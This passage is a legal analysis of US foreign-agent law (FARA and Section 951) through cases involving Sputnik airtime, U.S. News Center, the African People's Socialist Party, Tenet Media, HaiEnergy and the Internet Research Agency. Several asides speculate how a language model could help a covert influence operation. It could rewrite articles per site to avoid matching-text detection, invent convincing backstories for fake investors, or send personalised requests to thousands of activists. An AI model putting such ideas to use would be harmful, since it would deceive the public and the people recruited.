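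In *Florida FARA Case Leaves Troubling Precedent* (Inside Political Law, 2019), Covington lawyers sharply criticised the decision. They pointed out that the judge never considered FARA's commercial exemptions, because RM hadn't properly invoked them and the department hadn't raised them either. They argued that without those exemptions, the ruling's logic would also cover a cinema that contracts to show a foreign film or a publisher that signs a foreign novelist.

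They are right about the gap, but RM might well have lost anyway, because neither exemption covers political work that a foreign government directs. The department said Vladimir Putin had created Rossiya Segodnya to advance Russian interests abroad, and RM would have had the burden of proof. FARA.us describes a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court refused an earlier commercial exemption to lawyers working for Cuba, because work for a foreign government was not "private and nonpolitical". Congress loosened the exemptions two years later, so that case would not have settled RM's. A serious argument about whose interests Sputnik served would at least have made it harder for the department to win without a trial.

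RM said it could not afford an appeal, and a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, so the decision is a weak precedent, though it shows how a judge may read an airtime contract. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *U.S.-based news outlets funded by Russia ordered to register as foreign agents* lists the decision as a press freedom incident, alongside the order to RIA Global, a company that produced content for Sputnik.

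### The exclusion for American news outlets

Section 1(d) of FARA excludes American news services and publications from the definition of an agent when they are engaged in "bona fide news or journalistic activities". They may take advertisements and subscriptions, so a newspaper does not have to register just because it sells a full-page advertisement to a foreign tourist board.

The exclusion applies only if American citizens own at least 80 per cent of the outlet and its officers and directors are also citizens. No foreign principal, or agent required to register, may own, direct, supervise, control, subsidise or finance the outlet, or determine any of its policies. A newspaper or magazine must also have filed ownership information with the Postal Service. A website with no mailed edition would presumably have to qualify as a news service instead.

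U.S. News Center would have struggled to meet these conditions. If Sun, whom Quartz (2026) describes as a Chinese national, was an officer or owned more than a fifth of the site, that alone would have disqualified it. Even if the site had been entirely American-owned, the officials' instructions would probably have counted as direction. A single edited article might not have, but the defendants admitted to carrying out directives for years. RM's contract raises the same problem, because a foreign agency decided what aired for nearly the whole day.

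The Act's application is less clear when a sponsor gives a struggling local paper free articles and lets the editor choose among them. The editor keeps control, but the paper saves the cost of writing or buying copy, and the Act does not specify whether that saving is a subsidy. If it is, a sponsor with a language model could subsidize hundreds of papers for very little money.

Losing the exclusion doesn't automatically make an outlet an agent, since the government must still prove that it acted for a foreign principal. The dispute over *The Irish People* shows how difficult that can be. A district court ordered the paper to register in 1984, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order in 1986 and sent the case back. According to FARA.us, the paper shared staff, offices and telephones with the Irish Northern Aid Committee, received money from it, and took similar editorial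 positions, but the appeals court found this insufficient to establish agency. The parties then settled on terms that required more disclosure. The government had shown only that the paper and the committee were close, whereas the prosecutors in Wang's case had messages in which an official asked her for something and she did it.

Section 951 has no exclusion for news outlets, so an American editor who works at a foreign government's direction can commit a crime under it even if the paper is independently owned.

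### If a model had written the articles

If the Chinese official had used a language model to write the articles and still sent them to Wang over WeChat, very little of the evidence would change. Much more of it would be lost if automation went further and the official's staff could publish directly to her site through software.

| Evidence | A model writes, Wang still posts | A model writes, software posts |
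|---|---|---|
| Official's message supplying the article | Remains | Probably gone |
| Posting within minutes | Remains | Shows nothing about Wang |
| Edit on request | Remains | Gone, because staff can change the text themselves |
| Link and view count sent back | Remains | Gone, if staff can see the site's traffic |
| Same text on several sites | Gone, if the model rewrites it for each | Gone, if the model rewrites it for each |
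| Agreement setting up the arrangement | Remains, if anyone recorded it | Remains, if anyone recorded it |

The loss of matching text would matter mainly at the start of an investigation. In 2021 an outsider could have noticed several small sites posting the same essay within a short time and wondered whether they were connected. A model could give each site its own headline, examples and local angle at almost no cost. The chat would still show the official sending out the articles, but investigators would have less reason to look for it. They would also lose any human ghostwriter who might have kept drafts or agreed to testify.

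Wang might instead have used a model herself after the official sent her a topic and a few points to make. Her articles would then contain none of the official's phrases, so prosecutors couldn't compare wording as they proposed to do with Sue Mi Terry's articles. Wang could more plausibly say that the opinions were her own. But the official's brief would still be in the chat, and her prompts might repeat it. If the company that ran the model had kept her prompts, its records could show both the instruction and the finished article.

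Direct access to the site would be the most serious problem for prosecutors. Once Wang had handed over a password, she might never need another instruction, and prosecutors would have to prove why she handed it over and what she knew about the people using it. RM's case suggests that one standing agreement can be enough under FARA, because the judge needed no evidence of instructions about individual programmes. But RM put its agreement in writing and openly defended it in court as ordinary business. Wang and the official could have made theirs in a single unrecorded conversation.

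## The African People's Socialist Party: political allies acting on Russian requests

Eileen Wang pleaded guilty, so her case did not test whether a publisher who did what a foreign government asked could argue in defence that the opinions had always been their own. Omali Yeshitela had a better claim to that defence than most. In 1972 he founded the African People's Socialist Party, a Florida group that campaigns against colonialism, more than forty years before a Russian organisation began paying for his trips to Moscow. In 2024 a jury nevertheless convicted him, two Party colleagues and a former member of conspiring to act as Russian agents without notifying the Attorney General. On 5 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld all four convictions.

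### What Ionov asked for

The requests came from Aleksandr Ionov, who ran the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia. According to Chief Judge William Pryor (2026), in *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr*, Ionov was also an asset of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and regularly discussed the movement's work with two FSB officers, Yegor Popov and Aleksei Sukhodolov.

In May 2015 Ionov invited Party members to Russia at his movement's expense, and Yeshitela went. Soon Ionov and the Party were in touch almost every day. That July he gave the Party $500 and told Penny Hess, one of its members, that he needed her to draft a petition to the United Nations about genocide of African people in the United States. He explained that his movement could appear only as a co-writer or supporter because "we're not exactly black to demand it for ourselves." He wanted the draft "ASAP",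 then asked for it to go up on the White House and change.org websites two days later. Hess said she would "make that happen."

Yeshitela soon returned to Moscow for a conference. While he was there, Hess emailed him and two of his future co-defendants a Guardian article reporting that a charity founded by Vladimir Putin had funded the event. Back home, Yeshitela told Party members that Ionov's movement was clearly an "instrument of Russian government", and added, "This does not disturb us."

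In January 2016 Ionov pledged $12,000 for a four-city tour of protest encampments about genocide, but sent only $7,000. Yeshitela attributed the shortfall to Ionov having to justify the spending. Ionov's colleagues asked Hess for links or a report on where the protests took place and how many people came. Wang similarly sent her Chinese contact a view count. The two payments Pryor itemises total $7,500, about a hundredth of the cost of Qatar's hidden Yemen Watch campaign, though Ionov's movement also paid for travel.

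Other requests that year were for ordinary publishing. Ionov asked Hess to run two articles about Russians detained in America, and a colleague asked for a statement supporting Russia's Olympic team after officials banned some of its members. The Party published them. Later a member of the movement asked Yeshitela for a video congratulating the residents of the Donetsk People's Republic, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Ukraine. Yeshitela recorded it, and Ionov sent it to Popov.

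After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ionov thought Russia was losing the information war and made emergency calls to American anti-war groups. He asked Yeshitela for an official statement of support. Yeshitela released YouTube videos about "Russia's defensive war", including one with a caption saying that the Party stood with Putin. He also had Ionov on his broadcast.

In March Ionov asked for protests against Meta, Facebook's parent company, which he believed was allowing calls for violence against Russians. The Party scheduled one in Silicon Valley and another in San Francisco. Ionov also asked Augustus Romain, who had left the Party in 2018 and founded the Black Hammer Party, to protest against Meta. He sent Romain slogans to print on banners, booked flights and hotels, and asked for plenty of photographs and video to pass to the Russian media. Ionov evidently valued that protest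 largely because it would show Russians that Americans were protesting.

### A conspiracy without the crime

Prosecutors charged Yeshitela, Hess and Jesse Nevel, another Party member, with violating Section 951 and with conspiring to violate it. Romain faced only the conspiracy charge, alongside Ionov and the two FSB officers, who remain at large. The jury acquitted the first three of violating Section 951 but found all four Americans guilty of conspiracy. The judge sentenced Romain to 60 months' probation and each of the others to 36 months, with community service.

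Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to do something unlawful. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly joined and that one of the conspirators took some step, known as an overt act, to advance it. They do not have to show that the planned crime happened. The defence wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that they could convict of conspiracy only if they found the elements of a Section 951 violation. The appeals court agreed with the judge that this would have misstated the law.

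The split verdict is therefore lawful, but the facts make it hard to explain, because Party members plainly did several of the things Ionov asked for. *Fed court to decide landmark First Amendment case*, an article in the Party's newspaper, The Burning Spear, credits the acquittal to decades of print and video evidence that Yeshitela's opinions were his own. That may be right, although the same jurors convicted him of agreeing to act for Russia. Juries can also split the other way. Pickard's *Foreign agent crackdown continues* reports that in May 2026 a New York jury found Lu Jianwang guilty of acting as an unregistered agent but not guilty of conspiracy. Prosecutors had accused him of running an unofficial Chinese police station in Chinatown.

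A conspiracy charge suits a layered operation because anyone in the chain can commit the required overt act. The indictment listed the petition, the tour and the protests, but also Ionov's reports to his FSB handlers. In principle, a publisher who had agreed to take a government's direction could be guilty before running any articles, if someone abroad had already taken a step towards the plan. The difficulty for prosecutors is proving the agreement.

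### Why shared beliefs were no defence

The defendants argued that prosecutors had shown, at most, that they were "willing to do" what Ionov asked. They said they had held similar views before they met him, so they were his allies rather than his agents.

Pryor's answer depended on the word "direction" in Section 951's phrase "direction or control". Courts try to read each word in a statute as adding something, and "direction" would be redundant if it meant the same as "control". Pryor therefore read "direction" as the looser term, relying on dictionaries that define it as "guidance". He acknowledged that the defendants might have had a better argument if the statute had covered only control.

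On that reading, the jury could infer an agreement from the Party's repeatedly meeting Ionov's "needs" and "requests" over several years. The shared ideology counted against the defendants because it gave them a motive to join the conspiracy. Prosecutors did not have to show that the Party had followed an instruction against its own inclination. This ruling would make it harder to sustain a defence like Linda Sun's, that she would have done the same things anyway.

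However, the court decided only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, and it had to view the evidence in the government's favour. Pryor wrote that the judges could not adopt the defendants' view of the evidence "even if it is permissible". Another jury could acquit on the same evidence. The decision lets prosecutors bring political allies who act on foreign requests to trial, but it does not establish that all such allies are agents.

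The defendants also argued that prosecutors had not shown they knew they had to notify the Attorney General. The court held that prosecutors did not have to show this. Under two of its earlier decisions, *Campa* (2008) and *Duran* (2010), Section 951 is a crime of general intent, so prosecutors must prove that a defendant meant to do the acts but not that the defendant meant to break the law. The defendants cited two newer Supreme Court cases that required proof of knowledge under gun and drug statutes. Pryor distinguished both because those statutes contain words such as "knowingly" and Section 951 does not. A FARA conviction, by contrast, requires a wilful violation.

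This makes Section 951 harsh on an editor who knows a foreign government is behind a request but has never heard of the notice rule. An unwitting intermediary is not necessarily as exposed. Yeshitela knew whom he was dealing with and had told his colleagues, and Pryor relied on that knowledge in finding the evidence sufficient.

### Ionov's reports to Moscow

FBI agents took messages from the Party members' iCloud accounts and from Ionov's. A Russian-speaking agent testified that Ionov had reported to Popov and Sukhodolov on his work with the Party. The agent also outlined evidence that Popov had supplied the money Ionov passed on. Ionov told Popov to "trash the phones" when the Justice Department posted notice of the indictment online.

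The defendants argued that the jury should not have seen Ionov's chats with the officers. Hearsay rules generally bar a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. But a federal rule allows statements by a defendant's co-conspirator if the government shows that, more likely than not, a conspiracy existed, it included both the speaker and the defendant, and the speaker made the statement during the conspiracy and to further it.

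The Eleventh Circuit applied this rule generously. It held that the conspirators' own statements could prove the conspiracy, without independent evidence, and that a message furthers a conspiracy if it merely keeps another member informed of progress. The defendants also argued that Ionov could not have been conspiring with people he wanted to harm, citing a message in which he told Popov that they were "ruining" the Party. Pryor replied that even if Ionov wanted to ruin the Party, he still wanted it to act for Russia.

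A trial judge had been much stricter in the case of Bijan Rafiekian, the consultant whose firm worked on the covert Turkish campaign. In 2019 the judge ruled that prosecutors had not shown a conspiracy that included Rafiekian. Jurors could therefore use messages from Ekim Alptekin, the Turkish go-between, only as evidence of what Rafiekian had heard about Turkey's role, not as proof that Turkey had one.

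The generous approach could make up for a lot of missing evidence in a case about a covert publishing campaign. Contractors tend to report their successes to whoever is paying them, and if an American publisher has joined the agreement, prosecutors can use those reports against the publisher. The reports may be unreliable, because a contractor who wants more money has reason to exaggerate how well the Americans follow instructions. An unwitting publisher would have a strong objection to their use, because it never joined a conspiracy with the contractor who wrote them.

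### The First Amendment challenge

The defendants' main constitutional argument was that prosecutors had used Section 951 to punish lawful political speech. Their lawyer, Leonard Goodman, told the judges in July that the government had never used the law this way before and that nobody had accused his clients of planning espionage or destroying property (Manins, 2026, *Political activists seek landmark free-speech ruling in novel case*).

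American courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that target the content of speech. They apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws that affect speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Pryor accepted that the indictment "necessarily implicated speech", since it listed articles, online conferences and public statements. But he found Section 951 content-neutral because it applies to anything an agent does at a foreign government's direction, whatever the message. He compared it with the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. The Supreme Court treated that law as content-neutral because Congress was worried about a foreign adversary's control of the platform, not about particular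 videos.

Section 951 then passed intermediate scrutiny fairly easily. The government has an interest in knowing who is acting for foreign governments on its territory, and the law serves that interest by requiring agents to give notice. Once they have done so, they can say whatever they like. Pryor also cited *Meese v. Keene* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld FARA's use of the label "political propaganda" for foreign films, reasoning that the Act did not stop anyone from distributing them.

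The defence relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft. Pryor answered that Cohen's conviction had rested solely on speech, whereas Section 951 punishes a failure to notify the Attorney General, which expresses nothing. Judge Andrew Brasher had made the same point to Goodman at the hearing: "you just have to register if you do it."

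Yeshitela told supporters after the hearing that registering would have been wrong because he was not a Russian agent. This is the best objection to the court's reasoning. Giving notice is easy for someone who accepts being called a foreign agent, but a campaigner who rejects that description must either declare something they believe is false or risk prosecution. The looser the meaning of "direction", the more people face that choice. Section 951 at least does not require them to file publicly.

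Goodman also told the judges that the government could not credibly call this a content-neutral prosecution. His complaint was about how prosecutors choose their cases, but the court's answer was mainly about how Congress wrote the law. Pryor asked him about a person who spoke on Israel's behalf to defend its attack on Iran, implying that the same rule would apply. The law would cover that person, but fears of selective enforcement are about whether prosecutors would bring the case.

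*US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist newsweekly The Militant, calls the decision a blow to constitutional rights but wrongly describes it as a ruling on FARA. FARA requires public filings and labels, a heavier burden on agents than the law in this case imposes, so a court would have to assess that burden separately. *Meese v. Keene* suggests that the government would start with the advantage.

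### Do the appeals courts agree on "direction"?

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, had interpreted the same words when it reinstated Rafiekian's conviction. *United States v. Bijan Rafiekian* (Judge Wynn, 2021) held that an agent and a foreign government must both agree to the relationship. Acting in parallel with a government, or privately pledging loyalty to it, is not enough. The instructions can come through an intermediary, but a foreign government or official must be "on one end of the line."

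Wynn also held that "direction" requires less than an employer's control over an employee. An independent contractor who decides how to do the work can still be an agent. In Rafiekian's case, Alptekin reported that he had a "green light" to discuss the budget, then passed on "very specific expectations" after a meeting with Turkish ministers. Rafiekian drafted an opinion article that appeared under another man's name, and Alptekin later praised it as "right on target."

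The two courts therefore agree that direction is looser than control, but they seem to differ over how far compliance with requests can prove direction. In the Rafiekian case, the government argued at trial that anyone "willing to do something the foreign principal requests" was an agent. The Fourth Circuit rejected that test because Congress had used much broader wording in FARA and left it out of Section 951. The Party's lawyers said prosecutors had proved only such willingness, but the Eleventh Circuit still upheld the convictions. The decisions are compatible if a long series of granted requests is evidence of an agreement to take direction but cannot replace that agreement. In practice, though, Pryor's approach lets prosecutors get to a jury with less evidence.

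The Fourth Circuit also held that the exception for a "legal commercial transaction" is a defence, so defendants must raise it and prosecutors do not have to disprove it from the outset. Judge Wynn reasoned that would-be agents might otherwise avoid disclosure by turning their work into a commercial service.

The sharpest disagreement over "direction or control" comes from a terrorism case. Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in a New York subway tunnel after watching Islamic State (ISIS) videos that urged supporters to attack America. In *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026), the Second Circuit left his life sentence in place but reversed his conviction for providing ISIS with "personnel", which requires a person to work under a terrorist group's direction or control. The majority held that working "under" direction implies some constraint. ISIS did not know that Ullah existed and would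 have had no recourse if he had ignored its videos.

Judge Steven Menashi dissented, reading "direction" as guidance and finding that ISIS had given it. Pryor cited the dissent for that meaning and did not discuss the majority's view. But the two laws differ, because the terrorism statute expressly excludes people who act "entirely independently" of a group, and Section 951 has no such words. The facts also differ greatly. Ionov asked named people for particular things and followed up, so the Party might well have lost in New York too. The appeals courts therefore do not clearly conflict on Section 951. A New York defendant could still make good use of *Ullah*, whose majority listed FARA among the laws in which Congress pairs "direction" with "control" and inferred that Congress considers their meanings similar.

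Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'* that the decision effectively requires direct communication with a terrorist group. They contrast it with the case of Thomas Osadzinski, a student who wrote a computer script to copy ISIS propaganda and repost it on Telegram. Prosecutors had no evidence that he was in contact with ISIS, but the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction because he had followed instructions in its videos. Beck and colleagues believe that prosecutors could not have brought that case under *Ullah*. The *Ullah* majority, however, said it was not ruling out directions given through YouTube.

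This disagreement matters for automated outreach, in which a language model sends the same request to thousands of activists by name. Under Pryor's reading, activists who knew that a government was behind the messages and repeatedly complied might be agreeing to take guidance. Under the *Ullah* majority's reading, they could argue that nobody expected them in particular to act and that they were free to ignore the messages.

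The Supreme Court could resolve these questions, but published coverage up to early December 2026 reports no petition from the Party's leaders or Romain and no request for the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case. The usual 90-day deadline for petitioning the Supreme Court passed on 3 November, unless the defendants had sought a rehearing or more time.

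## Tenet Media: intermediaries who were not told who paid

The commentators who made videos for Tenet Media, a Tennessee company, say they did not know that Russian money was paying for the videos. Omali Yeshitela, by contrast, knew that a Russian organisation was behind the requests he granted. On 4 September 2024, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, of secretly funding and directing Tenet Media. The department charged nobody in the United States. On the same day, it also seized 32 web domains used in other Russian operations.

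According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), Tenet received about $9.7 million from foreign shell companies between October 2023 and August 2024. It published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is about 8,000 views per video and 60 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms. Petti (2024), in *The War on 'Foreign Influence'*, doubts that the money bought much influence, and cites a journalist who said his own social media posts had nearly 30 times as many views.

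About $8.7 million of the money went to three commentators' production companies. RT was mostly paying for well-known people and their audiences.

### How RT ran the company

In December 2022, one of Tenet's founders began working with the supposed representatives of "Eduard Grigoriann", who was presented as a rich financier wanting to fund a new YouTube channel. Neither Grigoriann nor his three representatives existed. Prosecutors say one person operated all four identities, but they do not say who.

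Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor whom the investor had hired. He edited videos and followed the founders' discussions of funding and contracts. Afanasyeva used two false names, and in the first half of 2024 she sent staff members links to about 841 video clips, which they routinely published. After gunmen killed about 145 people at a Moscow music venue that March, she asked for a video on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility. A commentator agreed to cover that angle, but the indictment does not allege that he knew the request came from a Russian.

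In June 2024 a Tenet founder let the two RT employees post directly to the company's accounts. A similar arrangement would have removed much of the evidence against Eileen Wang, but in Tenet's case the founder told a producer about it on Discord, a messaging platform, and prosecutors quoted the message.

The founders sent their invoices to a British company with no website. Seven other companies, in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, made the payments. The note on one transfer of $318,800 described it as a purchase of iPhones.

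### What the founders allegedly knew

The indictment does not name the company or its founders, but reporters soon identified the company as Tenet and the founders as Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, a Canadian couple living in Nashville. NBC News identified Chen through business records, according to NBC Bay Area's *How Lauren Chen went from 'alt-lite' YouTuber to alleged Russian asset*.

Chen had worked for RT before. From March 2021 to February 2022 she billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos, about 209 of which appeared on her own YouTube channels. In private messages she and Donovan called RT "the Russians". In May 2023, while recruiting commentators for Grigoriann, she told Donovan that she would "ask the russians" about hiring a producer. Two days later she told the producer she was waiting for the investors' approval. That September, with a payment overdue, she searched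 Google for "time in Moscow".

Prosecutors treat these messages as an admission that the founders knew their investors were Russian. The defence could argue that "the russians" meant a contractor, because in April 2023 one of Grigoriann's representatives had told Chen that a "Russian firm" would handle the channel's social media. Later that month Chen referred to the other side in the contract talks as the "french". The prosecution's reading is more convincing, because a social media contractor would not normally approve the hiring of a producer, but the evidence is less one-sided than it appears in the indictment.

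Mayer Brown describes the company as another victim of the deception. Prosecutors actually allege that the founders helped to deceive the commentators.

### What the commentators were told

*Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (Bridgman, Abrahams et al., 2024) names Tenet's six commentators as Benny Johnson, Dave Rubin, Tim Pool, Matt Christiansen, Tayler Hansen and Lauren Southern. All six have said they did not know about the Russian money (St. Denis, *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back*, 2026). The indictment specifically alleges the deception of only two, whom it calls Commentator-1 and Commentator-2. Merrick Garland, then the Attorney General, said more broadly at a press briefing that the company had never told "the influencers" about its ties to RT (Hot Air, *$10M and a Fake Investor*, 2024).

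Commentator-1 asked in February 2023 for something to read about Grigoriann, and by late April he was "really insisting" on it, according to Chen. She searched for the investor's name online. Prosecutors ran the same search in August 2024 and found nobody by that name. In May 2023, Grigoriann's representative sent her a one-page profile describing him as a banker who had worked in Brussels and France, and she passed it on.

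Commentator-1 objected to the term "social justice" in the profile, so Chen suggested a call. "Grigoriann" arranged it for 5 p.m. Paris time but turned up an hour early, when it was almost 5 p.m. in Moscow. He then searched for "time in Paris" and apologised. Commentator-1 eventually agreed to make four videos a week for $400,000 a month, plus bonuses.

Commentator-2, whose contract paid $100,000 a video, also wanted to know more about the people behind the company. Chen told the investor's side that she had assured him there would be time to get to know each other.

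### Two charges against people in Moscow

The first charge is conspiracy to violate FARA. Prosecutors allege that two RT employees, Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva, agreed to have Tenet and its founders act as unregistered agents. The two worked from Moscow, but Tenet, a Tennessee company, acted within the United States. An agreement between the two employees would be enough for a conspiracy, so prosecutors would not have to convict anyone at Tenet first.

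The second charge is conspiracy to launder money. Besides hiding the proceeds of a crime, the money laundering statute covers sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including felony violations of FARA. The money can come from a lawful source, such as a state broadcaster's budget. This charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with five for the FARA conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*.

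Neither defendant is likely to stand trial. Both are at large and probably in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. The charges may stop them from travelling to countries that would extradite them to the United States, but they can keep doing the same work from Moscow.

American courts could easily reach the commentators, and some of them may have been agents on a literal reading of FARA. The foreign transfers made up nearly 90 per cent of Tenet's bank deposits, which fits the Act's clause on intermediaries funded by a foreign principal. Even the cover story described a foreign principal, a private investor living in Paris.

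Prosecutors would still have trouble convicting the commentators. They would have to show that a commentator had made videos at someone's request or direction, but the commentators told reporters they would have made the same content anyway. Prosecutors would also have to prove a wilful violation, and someone who believed a European businessman was investing in a media company could plausibly have thought one of FARA's commercial exemptions applied. The Kyiv Independent suggests the wilfulness requirement may be why Pool and Rubin were not charged. Section 951 would be even harder to use against people who thought they were dealing with a private company.

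A civil order to register does not require wilfulness, but Tubefilter's *The shutdown of a Russia-backed media company raises new questions* (2024) reports that news of Tenet's closure came two days after the indictment became public. Under *Wynn*, courts in Washington could no longer order anyone to register once Tenet had closed. Commentators who believed the cover story therefore faced neither a realistic prospect of conviction nor, in those courts, an order to register. Their main risk was the cost of being investigated, which Mayer Brown warns its clients about. If RT had deceived the founders too, everyone who could be proved to have known who was paying might have been abroad.

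### The case since 2024

The case was still open in late December 2025, according to court records cited in The Bulwark's *Trump Admin Scores Visa for Founder of Russian Propaganda Outlet*. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind*, published on 1 June 2026, describes it as "open but in paralysis". Chen and Donovan had not been charged.

They did suffer other consequences. About thirty FBI agents searched their home on the day of the announcement, and the authorities froze their bank accounts. YouTube removed Tenet's channel and four others linked to Chen. The couple lost their right to work in the United States and left the country. Columbia Journalism Review reports that they had left by the end of 2024, while The Bulwark reports that they left in July 2025. They returned in December 2025 with help from Joe Rittenhouse, a State Department adviser, who said he was correcting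 "the wrongs of the past administration". Chen started a new show in April 2026. She denies the allegations and says Tenet's content reflected its creators' sincere beliefs.

Former prosecutors gave Columbia Journalism Review several guesses about why the founders were not charged. The government may have lacked evidence, Chen may have traded unrelated information for immunity, or officials may have wanted to expose the operation without a long court battle. No public evidence settles the question. FARA's five-year time limit would probably allow charges until about September 2029, but an administration that helped the couple return seems unlikely to charge them.

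In Canada, a House of Commons committee summoned Chen in November 2024. She refused to answer its questions, and the committee reported her refusal to the House as a possible breach of privilege, according to CKOM. Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, has asked whether Chen and Southern broke Canadian sanctions on RT by taking its money. Some of the payments allegedly went to a Canadian bank account. Neither the federal police nor the foreign ministry told St. Denis whether they were investigating. Canadian sanctions law punishes only wilful breaches, so it would be hard to use against anyone who believed Grigoriann was real.

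### HaiEnergy: buying distribution from strangers

Tenet needed long negotiations and large contracts, which left plenty of evidence. An earlier pro-China campaign, HaiEnergy, relied on cheap services that anyone could buy. In 2022, Mandiant, a cybersecurity company owned by Google, linked the campaign to a network of at least 72 fake news sites that used servers registered by Shanghai Haixun Technology, a Chinese public relations firm. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023) showed how the campaign also reached real American news sites in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*.

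The HaiEnergy campaign put articles out through two press release services. The articles then appeared on at least 32 subdomains, or separate sections, of genuine outlets' websites, including those of the Arizona Republic and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. An American company, FinancialContent, ran the technology behind these pages, probably as part of a service supplying stock market data. Its content sometimes went up without review, so a reader could see a HaiEnergy article under a newspaper's name when no editor there had read it or been asked to publish it. It is hard to see how such a newspaper could be anyone's agent.

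FinancialContent and the press release services are closer to being publishers, but Mandiant found no technical evidence connecting them to Haixun. One of the services, Times Newswire, also supplied much of the content for a separate network of at least 123 sites that Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) traced to operators in China.

Haixun also hired freelancers through Fiverr, an online marketplace, to promote the material on social media. Some had more than 100,000 followers. Mandiant declined to judge whether they knew they were part of a campaign. It also found that someone had reportedly been paid to stage two small protests in Washington in 2022 for "an unnamed client". One was against the American ban on goods from Xinjiang. The campaign then used videos of the protests as news. Atlas News' *Chinese Marketing Firm Orchestrates Pro-Beijing Influence Campaign in the US* (2023) adds that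 the hired protesters, some of them musicians and actors, appeared not to know what they were part of. Mandiant had no direct evidence that Haixun paid them.

Haixun is a Chinese company and so is itself a foreign principal, which means an American freelancer who posted political material at Haixun's request for pay might fit the definition of an agent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the Chinese state funded the campaign. The Record's *Pro-China influence campaign allegedly financed staged protests in Washington* reports that Haixun has Chinese police and government clients, but that nobody has established whether the state funded this campaign. One small online job is very weak evidence of a wilful violation, though, and an automated system could place thousands of such orders, each too small to make the freelancer wonder about the client.

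### Would deliberate avoidance of knowledge close the gap?

American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this applies only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness or even recklessness is not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying.

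This argument would be weak against Commentator-1, because he kept asking about the investor and was lied to. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz told a Canadian parliamentary committee that routinely checking who their clients are would have alerted the commentators to the suspicious profile, according to openparliament.ca. Her advice is sensible, but failing to check thoroughly is only carelessness. Commentator-2 apparently signed with fewer answers, for a fee that Chen had warned would be hard to earn back. Still, the fee was as consistent with a rich man who had political opinions as with a foreign government.

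The argument is stronger against the founders. Even if a jury accepted that "the russians" meant only a contractor, prosecutors could point to other warning signs. One of Grigoriann's representatives repeatedly misspelled his name, and another signed an email as Grigoriann by mistake. Companies outside the contract paid Tenet's invoices, often describing the payments as purchases of electronics. A jury might conclude that Chen forwarded the profile because she preferred not to find out more, although she could reply that she had at least searched for Grigoriann's name.

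Even then, prosecutors would have proved only that the founders knew who was paying, and would still have to prove that the founders knew their conduct was unlawful. Some appeals courts have accepted deliberate ignorance of a legal duty in place of knowledge in tax cases, so prosecutors might be able to make the same argument here. In conspiracy cases, the Second Circuit in New York lets prosecutors use deliberate ignorance to show that a defendant knew the plan's unlawful aim, but not that the defendant agreed to join it.

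Automation would weaken the argument further. Many of the warning signs at Tenet arose because one person struggled to keep track of four identities and two time zones. A language model could avoid most of those slips and also write the interviews, company pages and news coverage that Commentator-1 asked to see. A commentator who searched for the investor would find plenty of reassuring material, and prosecutors could hardly accuse them of deliberately avoiding the truth.

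## Doppelganger, the RT bot farm and DC Weekly: AI-assisted operations run from abroad

Tenet Media had founders in Nashville whom prosecutors could have charged. An operation that publishes on its own websites and posts through invented accounts may have nobody in the United States. FARA and Section 951 are then hard to apply, because no agent is acting on American soil and prosecutors cannot reach the people giving the orders. In 2018 American prosecutors tried to get around this problem by charging Russians with deceiving the government. In 2024 they targeted the operations' internet domains instead.

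### The Internet Research Agency and Concord

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. In February 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, obtained an indictment of the agency, 13 Russians and two companies that had allegedly funded the work. One of the two companies was Concord Management and Consulting, owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin.

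The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers using deceit to obstruct a government agency, even when no money is involved. Prosecutors said the defendants had obstructed the Federal Election Commission, which polices foreign spending on elections; the State Department, which issues visas; and the Justice Department, which administers FARA. They alleged that the defendants had kept the Justice Department from finding out who should register by posing as Americans and hiding their funding, but they did not charge anyone with violating FARA itself.

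This theory suits an operation run from abroad because prosecutors need only an agreement to deceive and a step towards carrying it out. They do not have to find an agent in the United States who wilfully failed to register. If the defendants had used a language model to invent the American personas, that would have been part of the deceit. Concord hired American lawyers to challenge the theory, but in November 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to dismiss the charge. She held that prosecutors did not have to prove a violation of FARA or election law if the defendants had agreed to obstruct the agencies by deception.

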